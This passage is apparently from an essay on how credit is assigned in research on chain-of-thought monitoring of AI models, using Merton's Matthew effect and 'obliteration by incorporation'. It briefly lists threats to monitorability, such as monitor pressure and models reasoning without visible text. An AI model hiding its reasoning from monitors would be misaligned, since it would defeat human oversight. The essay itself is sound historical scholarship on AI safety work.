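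*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* assigns credit more carefully than the other four. It cites Korbak and colleagues for arguing that monitorability is an excellent tool that we have through good fortune, which describes their argument fairly and doesn't credit them with inventing the monitor. It cites a different source for each threat: Baker and colleagues for monitor pressure, Carroll and colleagues for accidentally grading the chain of thought, Shah and Dragan for reasoning without text, and Drori and colleagues for the problem that the same model writes both the chain of thought and the answer.

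All of those sources date from 2025 or 2026, but Lanham warned about the first threat in 2022, and Kokotajlo and Demski proposed a solution to the last one in 2024. Citing the newest paper with evidence for each threat gives readers the best information about the threat but very little about its history.

### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton described two processes that could explain who gets the credit here. He named the first in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more. He argued that well-known scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. Merton relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later wrote that she should have been his coauthor.

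The effect can appear when people of unequal fame work together and readers assume the famous one had the ideas, or when two people make the same discovery independently and the better-known one gets the credit. Merton thought this was unfair to individuals but could help scientific communication, because busy readers notice a paper sooner if they recognize a name on it.

The press coverage fits the first case fairly well. Nolan and Al-Sibai both named people whom readers might recognize and left out the two writers, but neither credited Hinton or Sutskever with the argument. The famous names got attention, which Baker wanted from the paper, and perhaps some reflected credit. This is a milder effect than the one Merton's laureates described.

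Researchers mostly don't credit the famous names, because the usual citation gives only the first author listed. "Korbak et al." credits someone Fortune's readers had never heard of and leaves out Hinton, Legg and Yoshua Bengio. It is also unfair to Balesni, who was an equal first author. If the two had been listed alphabetically, the citation would be "Balesni et al." Writing "Korbak, Balesni et al." would avoid the problem by adding one word.

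The second case, in which several people have the same idea, matters more for Lanham. The later documents credit well-known people at large companies for ideas that she published first, as the Matthew effect predicts. But researchers in 2025 also had reasoning models to study, and Baker and colleagues had an experiment, so the citations don't show whether fame or better evidence earned them the credit.

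Yudkowsky's case is a better test of whether fame determines who gets credit. He is probably more famous than Baker, and he stated the principle behind the warning almost three years earlier, but the Frontier Model Forum and *Reward Misspecification* both cite Baker and colleagues. Drori and colleagues likewise get the credit for a problem that Kokotajlo, who is much better known to the public, had already tried to solve. In both cases, the credit went to an experimental paper rather than an earlier essay or blog post by someone more prominent. This looks like a preference for recent papers with results, which would have worked against Lanham's 2022 post even if she had been famous.

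### Obliteration by incorporation

Merton called his second process *obliteration by incorporation*. An idea becomes so widely known that people stop citing its source. For example, people don't cite Newton when they mention gravity. Merton thought well-informed writers often start the process innocently, leaving out the source because they assume their readers know it. Readers who don't know it then credit the writer who told them.

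The Frontier Model Forum explains the phrase "chain of thought" to beginners and uses it throughout its brief without citing Wei and colleagues, who coined it in 2022. The brief also says that process supervision "has been proposed" as a way to improve safety, without saying by whom. Taylor and colleagues cite no source when they write that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor, though few readers would expect one by December 2026.

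It is less clear that Lanham lost credit in this way. The idea would first have had to spread with her name attached, and there is little sign that people ever routinely cited her for CoT monitoring.

Korbak and colleagues define a CoT monitor without citing a source. This would fit Merton's account of how the process begins only if they left out the source because they thought the idea too familiar to need one. Whatever their reason, a newcomer who read the definition would naturally credit them.

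The position paper may already be going uncredited for its own contribution. The Frontier Model Forum's brief cites it for the limits of the Transformer and the fragility of monitorability, subjects on which others had published earlier. But the brief has no footnote for its recommendations to publish monitorability scores and use them in development decisions, the requests that seem to have been new in July 2025. A reader tracing claim D back from the brief would therefore find no pointer to the people who first made it. The Forum does have a good reason to present recommendations as its own, since it wants its members to adopt them.

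A more convincing test for Lanham would measure, for each year from 2022, the share of papers on overseeing written reasoning that cite her proposal. A share that rose and then fell while the subject grew would suggest obliteration, and one that was always near zero would mean that most researchers never knew about her post. Either way, the loss of credit isn't permanent, because Hase and Potts quoted her proposal in 2026 and readers of their history can now cite it.
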